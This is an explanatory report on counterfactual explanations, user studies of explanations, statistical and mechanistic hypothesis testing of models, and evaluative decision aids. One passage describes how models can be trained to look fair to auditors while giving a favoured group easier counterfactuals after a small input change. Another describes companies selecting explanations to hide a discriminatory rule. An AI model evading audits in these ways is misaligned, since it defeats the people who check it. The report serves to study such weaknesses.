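| Global sufficient | Values that rule out this output for everyone who has them | g = 25 together with t = 2 |
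| Sceptical sufficient | Values she lacks that rule out this output for everyone who has them | g = 40 |
| Credulous sufficient | Values she lacks that would change her own output | t = 2 |

Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons, which are not guaranteed to hold for other people. That is why two years would be enough for Ana but not for applicant D, whereas a g of 40 would be enough for anyone. A search for the nearest change does not favour the statement that generalises.

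Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an answer that contains only new values and holds for everyone who has them. They think necessary reasons would suit people best, because one short statement covers every possible replacement. If the lender recorded only whether an applicant had reached two years, "less than two years" would be a local necessary reason for Ana's refusal. They base this preference on general findings that people like brief explanations, and they did not test the five types on anyone.

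### When the person has to act on the advice

Ana may want to know how to get a loan next time. Researchers use the term recourse for changes that a person could feasibly make to reverse a decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, distinguish three meanings of the term: naming the inputs that would have to change, the actions that would change those inputs, or the actions that would change the real outcome the model is meant to predict. The difference between the last two matters to a lender because if Ana moved 15 thousand of debt into her brother's name, the model would approve her, but she might be no more likely to repay.

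The search formulas assume that each feature can change by itself, but in practice changing one often changes others. Suppose Ana reads that a higher income would help and takes a new job that pays 55. Her g rises to 35, still below 40, and her time in the job goes back to zero. The model refuses her again, and she is two years from approval instead of one. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh mention medical advice to gain weight while lowering one's body mass index, which an adult cannot do because the index is calculated from weight and height.

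The usual remedy is to use causal knowledge. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) compares DiCE with the method of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and stresses that DiCE and similar methods query only the trained model. Pearl's method also needs a causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable depends on others. The method infers a person's background circumstances from what happened, changes one variable, and recalculates everything that depends on it. If it changed Ana's employer, it would also reset her time in the job. A simpler option is to generate counterfactuals as usual and discard those that break a known causal rule. Mothilal and colleagues propose this to remove suggestions such as getting a higher degree while becoming younger.

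Wachter and colleagues answer that many uses of counterfactuals don't need a causal model. One use is to help people find errors in their data, and a clerk who mistypes Ana's debt does not change her income. If she really owed 2 thousand, a letter saying that a debt of 5 thousand would have been low enough should make her suspicious. Wachter and colleagues add that an accurate causal model of variables such as age, weight and number of pregnancies would be very hard to build and to explain to the public. This is a good defence of counterfactuals as descriptions of a model, but it does not help someone who changes jobs because of a counterfactual.

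Even causally sound advice can become outdated. Mothilal and colleagues assume that the model stays the same, but a lender may well retrain its model during the year Ana waits.

### What happens when people use them

For years, researchers designed counterfactual methods mostly on intuition. Keane and colleagues surveyed 117 papers, 100 of which proposed a method. Only 36 of the 117 reported any user study, and only 25 of the 100 tested their proposed method with users. Just seven compared one method with another. Keane and colleagues knew of no study that had established which measure of distance matches people's sense of closeness, although the search for a counterfactual depends on that measure.

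People may also prefer less sparse explanations than designers aim for. Keane and colleagues report that when Förster and colleagues varied the number of changed features, people rated explanations with two or three changes well above those with one. Ana might therefore prefer an explanation with more changes than the formula gives her, but her preference wouldn't show that she understood it better.

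Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured understanding as well as preference. They showed 127 people a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on weight, sex, units drunk, drinking time and whether the stomach was full. Participants first judged 40 cases, with feedback after each. One group's feedback included a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a causal explanation (called a factual explanation in this report), for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's output for 40 new cases without help.

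| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, but not significantly better than the causal group. The gain over no explanation was less than 5 percentage points, and even the counterfactual group got more than a third of the cases wrong on average. People were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more. Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation can make people feel better about a system without teaching them much about it. However, the counterfactual group's ratings were not higher than the control group's by a statistically significant amount, so part of the difference between counterfactual and causal ratings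 comes from people disliking the causal explanations.

The counterfactuals also contained more information, since John's explanation included a second value, 3 units, and the app's output for it. The small advantage may come mainly from that extra case rather than the counterfactual wording.

People improved between the two phases on features with two possible values, such as a full or empty stomach, but not on numerical features such as weight. This was true whichever explanation they had seen. Warren and colleagues point out that no current method prioritizes two-valued features. Ana might learn more from "you have not reached two years" than from an exact income.

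Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, matched the content of causal and counterfactual explanations more closely. One group might read the causal explanation that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach, and another the counterfactual that he would have been over it if he had drunk on an empty stomach. They also added an unfamiliar subject, the safety of chemicals. In their first experiment, 177 people rated the explanations for 16 cases and then predicted the system's output for 16 others. Participants judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but counterfactuals did not make their predictions more accurate than causal explanations did.

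In a second experiment, people made their own decisions instead of predicting the system's, and this time counterfactuals improved accuracy more than causal explanations did. Celar and Byrne had expected counterfactuals to convey more, because a person who hears one imagines both what happened and what might have happened. Their results suggest that this may help people make decisions more than it helps them predict a system's. They had no group without explanations, so they can't show how much either type helps.

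The system's outputs were correct in these two experiments, and people did better with alcohol than with chemicals. In two further experiments, the outputs and explanations were wrong, and people made fewer accurate judgements about alcohol than about chemicals. They also found the explanations less helpful for alcohol. People's existing beliefs about a subject can therefore help or hinder them, depending on whether the system is right.

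People can also follow bad advice despite seeing a counterfactual. Warren and colleagues report that in the study by van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw contrastive explanations tended to follow the system even when it was wrong.

### Who chooses the counterfactual?

A complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, and these can involve incompatible changes to the input. The standard response is to show several, which Wachter and colleagues recommended from the start and DiCE automates. But showing three or four still leaves out almost all the candidates, so someone has to decide which ones a person sees.

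Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that this freedom invites explanation hacking. They compare it to p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until a result looks statistically significant. A company can similarly search its counterfactuals until it finds one that serves its interests. Suppose the lender's rule about time in the job most affects people who have recently returned from parental leave, and the lender doesn't want to discuss it. It could measure the spread of income over all its customers, so that the nearest counterfactual for applicants like Ana is a change in income. Its letters to them would then be true without mentioning the rule.

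Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give the example of a 65-year-old whom a bank's model turns down for a loan mainly because of age. One counterfactual is that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger. Another is that it would have done so if the applicant had 50,000 dollars less debt and 20,000 dollars more income a year. The applicant can act only on the second, so a bank that puts recourse first would send that one. The applicant would then never learn that age was the main reason, which might have been grounds for a legal challenge. They add that such advice shifts responsibility from the bank to the applicant. They compare the bank to a landlord whose illegal building materials let a fire spread, and who then tells the tenants they should have kept less furniture along the walls.

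They conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding, even when the person cannot act on them. On this view, an impossible counterfactual, such as being ten years younger, is legitimate if the model treats age like any other numeric input.

Defenders of recourse reply that people need to make plans, and that knowing how to reverse a decision gives them some control over their future. This is hard to dismiss, since someone who needs a loan may care more about getting it than about the model. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also offer principles rather than a working method. Their suggestions include looking for features that matter across many people's counterfactuals and preferring counterfactuals close to the decision boundary. The second brings back the problem of choosing a distance.

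The two aims conflict mainly when the bank sends only one counterfactual, and it could send the 65-year-old both. A regulator could also require lenders to fix their distance measure and their list of changeable features before they see any applications, much as scientists preregister analyses to prevent p-hacking. Ana's lender could still choose a convenient measure, but it would have to use the same one for every applicant.

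A dishonest company can also tamper with the model itself. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that slightly changing the starting input can lead a search to a very different counterfactual. They used this to train models that looked fair to an auditor because searches found similarly demanding changes for different groups. When the input was altered in a small, specific way, the same searches found far easier changes for members of a favoured group. The trick works on searches that stop at a nearby counterfactual without checking that it is the nearest. A solver like MACE's is a partial defence if the model is small enough for it to handle.

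### What European law asks for

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision, and proposed that companies give counterfactuals anyway. One attraction was that a company could do so without revealing how its model works, which it might regard as a trade secret.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided Case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have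 changed the result.

This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the Court presented them as one possible way to meet the duty and left the assessment to the national court. It also did not specify which of the possible differences a company must report. A letter to Ana about her time in the job and a letter about her income would both describe how different data would have changed the result.

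## How can a user test a hypothesis about a model?

When a lender sends Ana a counterfactual, the lender chooses which altered application she hears about. Someone who can run the model can instead choose which applications to try, and use them to check a belief they already hold. The belief must be about the model (a model hypothesis). A belief about the case being decided, such as that Ana would repay a loan, can't be tested this way.

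### Does job length matter?

Suppose the loan officer believes that job length does not matter to the lender's model. The officer can test this in five steps.

1. State the hypothesis precisely: changing t, and nothing else, never changes the output.
2. Derive a prediction that could fail. The model approves applicant B, who has a g of 25 and a t of 3, so it should also approve B at t = 1.
3. Change one thing. The officer lowers B's t to 1 and leaves g at 25.
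4. Run the model on the changed application.
5. Compare the result with a control, which here is B's original application.

The model approves the original application and refuses the changed one. The hypothesis covers every applicant, so this one result refutes it. If the officer had also lowered B's g to 15, the model would have refused B regardless of job length, and the officer would have learned nothing about t from the refusal.

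The officer could do the same for all ten applicants, changing t to 1 for anyone with two years or more and to 2 for everyone else.

| Applicants | g | Effect of moving t across 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, E | 25, 35 | Refusal becomes approval |
| B, F, I | 25, 35, 22 | Approval becomes refusal |
| C, H | 50, 60 | Still approved |
| D, G, J | 10, 15, 5 | Still refused |

The output flips only for A, B, E, F and I. An officer who tested only C, D, G, H and J would see five correct predictions and wrongly keep the hypothesis. The officer could easily pick those five in good faith because they are the clear-cut cases, with two applicants who have plenty of money and three who have very little. Job length matters only when g is at least 20 but below 40. The change in job length must also cross the two-year line to flip the output, so raising B's t from 3 to 4 would have left the approval in place.

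### Severe tests and confirmation bias

The five clear-cut applicants make a bad test because they could not have exposed the mistake. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021) applies the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test to this kind of problem. Mayo holds that passing a test is evidence for a claim only if the test is severe, meaning that it was very likely to find any flaws in the claim.

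Watson describes this with two error rates: α, the probability that the test rejects a true hypothesis, and β, the probability that it accepts a false one. The test's power is 1 − β. In the loan example, α is zero because changing t could not flip the output of a model that ignored it. The power depends on how the officer picks applicants. If the officer picks three at random from the table, the probability that all three are among the five unaffected applicants is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or 1 in 12, so the power is about 92 per cent. Testing all five of the unaffected, clear-cut applicants instead would take more work and have zero power.

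The test's power also depends on how the hypothesis is false. If job length affected only one of the ten applicants, a random sample of three would miss that person 70 per cent of the time. An officer who reports that the hypothesis passed should therefore say how large an exception the test could have detected.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to give it more weight. An officer who thinks money decides everything will readily think of applicants for whom it does. Picking applicants at random helps, as does asking a colleague who doubts the hypothesis to pick them. The officer can also write down beforehand what result would count against the hypothesis, which makes it harder to explain away.

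Watson complains that the most popular explanation software does not test its own claims or estimate their error rates. He thinks users have little reason to trust an explanation that has not passed such tests.

He also discusses inputs that could not occur, using an example from Hooker and Mentch in which a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy. A tester who shuffles pregnancy status among the patients will run the model on as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The model may do badly on these men, and pregnancy will then look important even if it has no bearing on the illness. Such inputs are acceptable when the tester wants to know what the model would do, as in an audit, but they mislead a tester who wants to learn about patients.

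### When the output varies from run to run

The lender's model always gives the same output for the same input, but language models often don't, so a single changed answer proves little. Suppose the lender uses a language model to draft replies to customers, and some drafts contain an apology that nobody asked for. A clerk suspects that the phrase "I was very upset" in a customer's message causes the apology. The clerk runs the message 50 times with that phrase and 50 times with "I was in Cardiff" in its place, starting a new conversation each time. The apology appears in 30 of the first 50 drafts and 12 of the second 50.

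A two-proportion test shows whether a gap like this could easily be chance. It divides the difference between the two rates by the typical size of a chance difference:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The two rates are p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.24, each from n = 50 runs. The overall rate, p, is 42 out of 100, or 0.42. The denominator is about 0.099, so z is 0.36/0.099, or about 3.65. If the phrase made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3 times in 10,000. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about 1 time in 20. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 18 to 54 percentage points, so the clerk has good evidence of an effect but only a rough idea of its size.

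The neutral phrase is necessary because deleting the suspect phrase would also shorten the message, and the extra words alone might matter. Suppose the apology appears in 5 of 50 drafts with no phrase at all. Comparing 30 with 5 would attribute a rise of 50 percentage points to the suspect phrase, but the words about Cardiff alone raised the rate by 14 points. Using a replacement of equal length in the same position rules out the extra words as the explanation. Several neutral phrases would be better still, because Cardiff might have some effect of its own.

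A test with too few runs has little power. With ten runs each, results of 6 and 2 would give rates similar to the clerk's original ones but a z of only 1.83, and the clerk might wrongly conclude that the phrase was harmless. Testing many phrases increases the chance of a false positive. Of 20 harmless phrases, one on average would look significant at the 1 in 20 level. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 1 in 400. The clerk's original result would still be significant at that level. Asking the language model why it apologised would be quicker, but the clerk would still need to test its answer.

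### Editing inputs with the What-If Tool

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes free software from Google that lets people run such tests without writing code. The user loads a trained model and a set of cases, picks a case, edits it and runs the model again. The tool needs no access to the model's internals. It can also find the most similar real case with a different output. Its partial dependence plots show how the output for one case changes as one feature moves across its range. For a numerical feature, the tool runs the model at ten evenly spaced values.

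In the loan example, Ana's plot for t would step up from refuse to approve at two years, and C's would be flat. The tool can also average the plots over all cases. For the ten applicants, the average would rise from 0.2 to 0.7 at two years. A flat average would be weaker evidence that a model ignores a feature, since rises for some people could cancel falls for others.

Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. One person had capital gains of 3,411 dollars and a score of 0.336. Raising the gains to 20,000 dollars lifted the score to 0.991, which suggests the hypothesis that larger gains always raise the score. But the most similar person the network classified as high-income had no capital gains, like about 90 per cent of the people in the data. The plot showed that the hypothesis was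 false, because the network associates small gains with low incomes, large gains with high incomes, and zero with neither in particular. A tester who tried only increases from 3,411 dollars would not have discovered this.

The tool also exposed a fault in a model that a large technology company was using. A researcher there expected one feature to matter a great deal, but its plot was flat for every case they looked at, so they hypothesized that the model never used it. Flat plots for a few cases could have been like those of C, D, G, H and J, but the researcher then checked the code and found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model.

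In another example, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model to imitate Boston police officers' decisions about whether to frisk people they had stopped. The students expected age, race and gender to matter, and all three did. They had not planned to look much at the officer's ID number. But for many encounters, the nearest case with the other output differed only in that number, apart from the date and time, so the students concluded that the officer mattered most.

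The tool's developers chose these success stories, and there was no comparison group, so the stories show that the tool can uncover errors but not how often it does. The developers had hoped that journalists and activists would use it, but in practice they restricted it to people with some experience of machine learning, because users needed a trained model and a data set.

### Testing whether a concept matters

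People might ask whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, but they rarely have hypotheses about the pixels it receives. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for answering questions about concepts such as stripes.

The user first collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. A neural network processes a picture in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The software records one layer's activations for every picture and trains a simple classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

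The next step is to calculate how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations for a picture x moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for the picture, h is the zebra score as a function of those activations, and ∇h lists how steeply the score rises with each activation. Suppose the layer has only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the slopes are 2 and −1. Then S is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so making the activations more "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. It doesn't depend on the size of S, so a concept that raises the zebra score only slightly, but does so for every zebra picture, would get the maximum TCAV score of 1.

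Even a set of unrelated pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. A meaningless direction is as likely to lower the zebra score as to raise it, so its TCAV scores should average about 0.5. The software uses a t-test to check whether a concept's average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, and discards concepts that fail. In one layer of a well-known network, stripes passed this test for zebras, but dots failed despite a high score.

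To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with a caption written in each picture. The share of wrong captions differed between the networks. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions. The worse a network did, the more it must have relied on the captions rather than the rest of the picture. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these results.

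Fifty crowd workers tried to answer the same question using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced an output. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is good evidence against relying on the maps alone. But no crowd workers saw the TCAV scores, so the experiment does not compare how well people understand the two methods.

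TCAV was also useful on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the model gave weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. It often graded grade 1 cases as 2, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight.

The user defines the concept with a set of pictures, which may have more in common than the user intended. When Kim and colleagues built a concept from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because executives wear suits. A test of whether a network responds to "executives" could therefore partly measure its response to suits.

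### Testing claims about a model's internal computation

Some hypotheses concern how a model computes its output, which mechanistic interpretability studies. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a black box's internal details. Predictions also follow from such a hypothesis. For example, if a component carries only certain information, then replacing its activation with another that carries the same information should not change the output.

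*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) turns this into a systematic test. Suppose a neural network has learned to imitate the lender's model, and someone claims that one of its units records only whether t is at least 2. Ana and C have both been in the job for one year, so if the claim is right, the network will still refuse Ana when the tester replaces the unit's activation for her with its activation for C. If the unit also records whether g is at least 40, which is true of C, the network may now approve her. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis allows. It also replaces the activations of parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs, then measures how much of the original performance remains.

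On this scale, 100 per cent is the original network's performance and 0 is its performance when the tester randomly shuffles the correct answers. Redwood Research tested an account of a small network that checks whether brackets balance. A version that described only the main components and part of their workings recovered 88 per cent of the performance. The most detailed version recovered 72 per cent, because a more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail. The group also studied induction, in which a model copies an earlier pattern. For example, a language model that has read "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" continues with "ley". The standard account of induction recovered only 35 per cent of the performance, but this rose to 86 per cent after several revisions.

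It is unclear how good 86 per cent is. One of the researchers later admitted being confused about how to interpret these figures. Another thought the main contribution was the negative finding that explanations of network internals were less faithful than people had claimed. The group gave up interpretability work a few months later. A commenter replied that other researchers had used such tests on very small networks with decent results, and that an account of how one network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

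*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests claims about circuits, which are small parts of a network that supposedly do a particular task. An ideal circuit would meet three conditions. It would do the task as well as the whole model, so that each beats the other about equally often (equivalence). If the circuit were disabled, the rest of the network's performance would be unrelated to the whole model's (independence). The circuit would also contain no unnecessary connections (minimality). The minimality test adds random connections to the circuit and checks whether removing an original connection does more damage than removing an added one.

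The researchers applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into networks and four that earlier researchers had found in trained ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Working out who received something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
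| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The built-in circuits act as a control, since a test that failed them would be too strict. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no departure from the ideal, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a departure. The induction circuit may therefore have passed the independence test because the circuit is good or because the test is weak.

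All four circuits found in trained networks, including those that failed the strict tests, imitated the whole model better than random circuits did. In two cases this held even when the random circuits were 90 per cent of the model's size. Some of the four were much larger than necessary. For example, the circuit for choosing a later year worked as well with about half of its connections removed.

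The results depended on the method used to disable a connection. One method replaces its activations with those from a similar sentence that lacks the key fact, such as one with the year 1901 in place of 1973. The reason is the same as for the clerk's neutral phrase. Another method sets the activations to zero. With the similar sentence, disabling the entire model did less harm on two tasks than disabling only the circuit, which makes little sense if the damage measures the circuit's importance. This did not happen with zeros.

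### Language-model agents as testers

These methods all need someone to supply a hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may never find the structure that is there. Several projects in 2026 gave this job to agents, language models that can run code and choose their next step.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an agent called HYVE that follows much the same steps as the loan officer. HYVE observes one component of a circuit and proposes a hypothesis about what that component does. It then writes a plan stating the prediction, the intervention and the result that would refute the hypothesis, before writing and running the code. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HYVE records the failure and proposes another hypothesis.

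A loop that continues until a hypothesis passes has the same problem as testing 20 phrases. If a test wrongly passes 1 false hypothesis in 20, an agent that tries ten false ones has a 40 per cent chance of accepting at least one. The agent also designs the test and judges the outcome, so a misunderstanding could affect both. *Mechanist* (2026) uses separate agents to propose, experiment and verify, and adds a review by another language model, GPT-5.4. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that records the tests and numerical results for each hypothesis, so a person could count the failed attempts. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists three to five plausible hypotheses in each round before choosing its next experiments, so it at least considers rival explanations.

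Agents may also be too lenient when testing hypotheses they favour. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) studied agents working on research questions in general. One of them spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. The researchers then required an agent to state a probability for each hypothesis and revise it as evidence came in. They say the results could mean either that the agent gave high initial probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it did not test those hypotheses severely enough to overturn them.

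Other work tests hypotheses about behaviour without looking inside the model. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generated hypotheses about how agents' behaviour changed during training. A language model then tried to tell earlier behaviour from later, with and without a hypothesis to help. A hypothesis counted as useful if it significantly raised the model's accuracy. This standard is demanding in one respect, because a hypothesis can sound convincing and still not help tell the stages apart. But one version of the test, which used 50 pairs of examples, drew one example in each pair from those that had suggested the hypothesis. This version can show that the hypothesis is sometimes true, but it will exaggerate how often the hypothesis helps with typical examples.

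*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly argues that explanations from agents that study only behaviour are valuable if they let people predict what a model will do in cases the agent has not seen. The survey adds that an agent could also check whether a model's activations reveal a person's gender, then alter the activations along the direction that encodes gender to see whether the model uses the information. The second step is needed because a network can carry information that has no effect on its output.

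### What a passed test leaves open

Even a severe test supports a hypothesis only over alternatives that would have produced a different result. The clerk's 100 drafts are good evidence that "I was very upset" makes the apology more likely than "I was in Cardiff" does. But they fit both the hypothesis that the language model responds to distress in general and the hypothesis that it responds to the single word "upset". To separate these, the clerk could try "I cried all night", which expresses distress without using that word. The drafts also all came from one customer's message, and the phrase might have no effect in another.

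Tests of a model's internals have the same limit. Redwood Research notes that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, because the hypotheses about them permit the same replacements. It can also pass a hypothesis that omits a part of the network that suppresses the behaviour.

In such cases, the tester needs an input on which the rival hypotheses disagree, because more tests of the same kind won't help. Suppose Ana now thinks that the lender's model approves people with under two years in the job once their g reaches 45. Both this cut-off and the true one, 40, fit all ten applicants, since the model refused E at 35 and approved C at 50. An application with a g of 42 and one year in the job would separate the two. The model approves it, so 45 is wrong, but a cut-off of 38 would still fit every result.

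## Should a decision aid test the user's answer instead of defending its own?

A loan officer cannot find out whether Ana would repay a loan by running the lender's model. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed evaluative AI for questions like this. It tests the officer's own answer against the evidence instead of recommending one. Researchers have since built such tools and compared them with tools that recommend answers, with mixed results.

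### Miller's proposal

Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against that idea and any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. The audience was judging descriptions, though, and Buçinca and colleagues found that people who actually use decision aids often prefer the design that takes less effort.

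Recommendation-driven support resembles Bluster. Miller argues that people struggle to judge how far to trust a recommendation, so they accept wrong ones and reject right ones. They also lose control over which options they get feedback on. If the officer thinks Ana would repay and the tool recommends a refusal, the explanation gives only the reasons for refusing. A counterfactual explanation would tell the officer why the tool did not recommend a loan, but not why a loan might be the right choice. Miller is also unconvinced by designs that delay the recommendation so that people think first, because the tool still acts like Bluster after the delay.

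He bases his alternative on abductive reasoning, forming hypotheses to explain an observation and judging how plausible they are. In the philosopher Charles Peirce's account, a person notices something surprising, thinks of possible causes, and looks for evidence for and against them. The person then settles on one, perhaps provisionally, and reconsiders if new evidence turns up. The data/frame theory, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed from studies of expert decision makers, describes a similar process. A frame is a person's current account of the situation, and the data are observations and what the person infers from them. The person uses the frame to decide which data to look for next, then keeps, adjusts or replaces the frame based on the data.

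A doctor using a decision aid has to work out what is wrong with the patient and whether the aid's reasoning is sound. Miller points out that ordinary explanations help the doctor judge the aid's reasoning. They treat the AI's diagnosis as the event to explain, and the doctor's hypotheses are about how the AI reached it. Evaluative AI instead treats the symptoms as the event to explain, and the hypotheses are the illnesses that might have caused them.

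The most relevant evidence Miller cites is a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then tested it by looking for evidence against it. Miller therefore wants tools to use experts' intuition rather than suppress it. However, those trainees tested their conclusions without being told to, and other people may not use contrary evidence in the same way when a tool offers it.

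Miller illustrates the idea with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. A doctor supplies an image and some facts about the patient, and the tool highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has a certain colour, is scarred and sometimes bleeds) and the evidence against it (the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour). The doctor can then look at the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

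Highlighting three of seven diagnoses still weakly recommends them, and a doctor may never look at the other four. Miller lists alternatives, including a tool that does nothing until the doctor has chosen a diagnosis and intervenes only if its own result differs by more than some threshold.

He concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, but thinks this is less likely when they control what they see and the tool follows the way they already reason. He also expects evaluative AI to take more effort and to be less popular. He proposes it for important, infrequent decisions when the person responsible has time to explore the options, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in bulk. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, adopts the idea and adds that people who direct their own reasoning may regret a bad outcome less. Both papers argue for their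 positions without testing them.

### Weight of evidence

A tool that offers evidence for and against a hypothesis needs a way to measure it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the weight of evidence, a measure associated with the statistician I. J. Good. For a hypothesis h and an observation e, it is

woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The fraction, known as the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Its logarithm, the weight of evidence, is positive when the observation supports the hypothesis, negative when it counts against it, and zero when it makes no difference. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under Bayes' rule, adding the weight of evidence to the logarithm of the odds before the observation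 gives the logarithm of the odds after it.

Suppose the lender has repayment records from before it adopted its model, and one borrower in five defaulted. The officer wants to test the hypothesis that Ana would default. Borrowers who defaulted were three times as likely as those who repaid to have been in their job for a single year, and half as likely to have a surplus like Ana's.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Odds of default | Probability of default |
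|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| One year in the job | 3 | +1.10 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Surplus of 25 thousand | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.375 | 0.27 |

The two weights add up to +0.41, so on balance the evidence favours default. But Ana still has a 73 per cent chance of repaying, because defaults were uncommon to begin with. An officer who saw only the positive total might refuse her a loan. The display therefore needs to show the starting probability as well as the weights.

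People can also disagree with a weight. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion, which might have a high weight in the model even though a doctor knows it is irrelevant. They represent such disagreement by multiplying each weight by the importance the person gives it, which would be zero for the hair.

Adding the weights of separate features is exact only if the features are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Le and colleagues calculated their weights with naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class. With two classes, such as repay and default, that assumption makes the sum exact, because "not default" is a single class. With three or more, the alternative to a hypothesis is a mixture of classes, and features are generally not independent across a mixture.

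Suppose low, medium and high house prices are equally common. One in ten low-priced houses is large, as are five in ten medium-priced houses and nine in ten high-priced ones. The same proportions are new, and size and age are independent within each class. Among houses that are not medium-priced, half are large and half are new, just as among medium-priced ones, so each fact alone has a weight of zero for "medium", and the two weights sum to zero. But a house that is both large and new is probably high-priced. Such houses make up 25 per cent of the medium class and 41 per cent of the other two combined, so the correct weight for the two facts together is log(0.25/0.41), or about −0.49. Probabilities calculated from the summed weights for all three prices would add up to 116 per cent.

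### The house-price experiment

Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 people recruited online, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, including its age, location and construction quality. One group also saw the model's answer and the weight of evidence for that answer. A second group saw the same evidence without the answer or the price it referred to. The third, hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for all three prices but not the model's answer.

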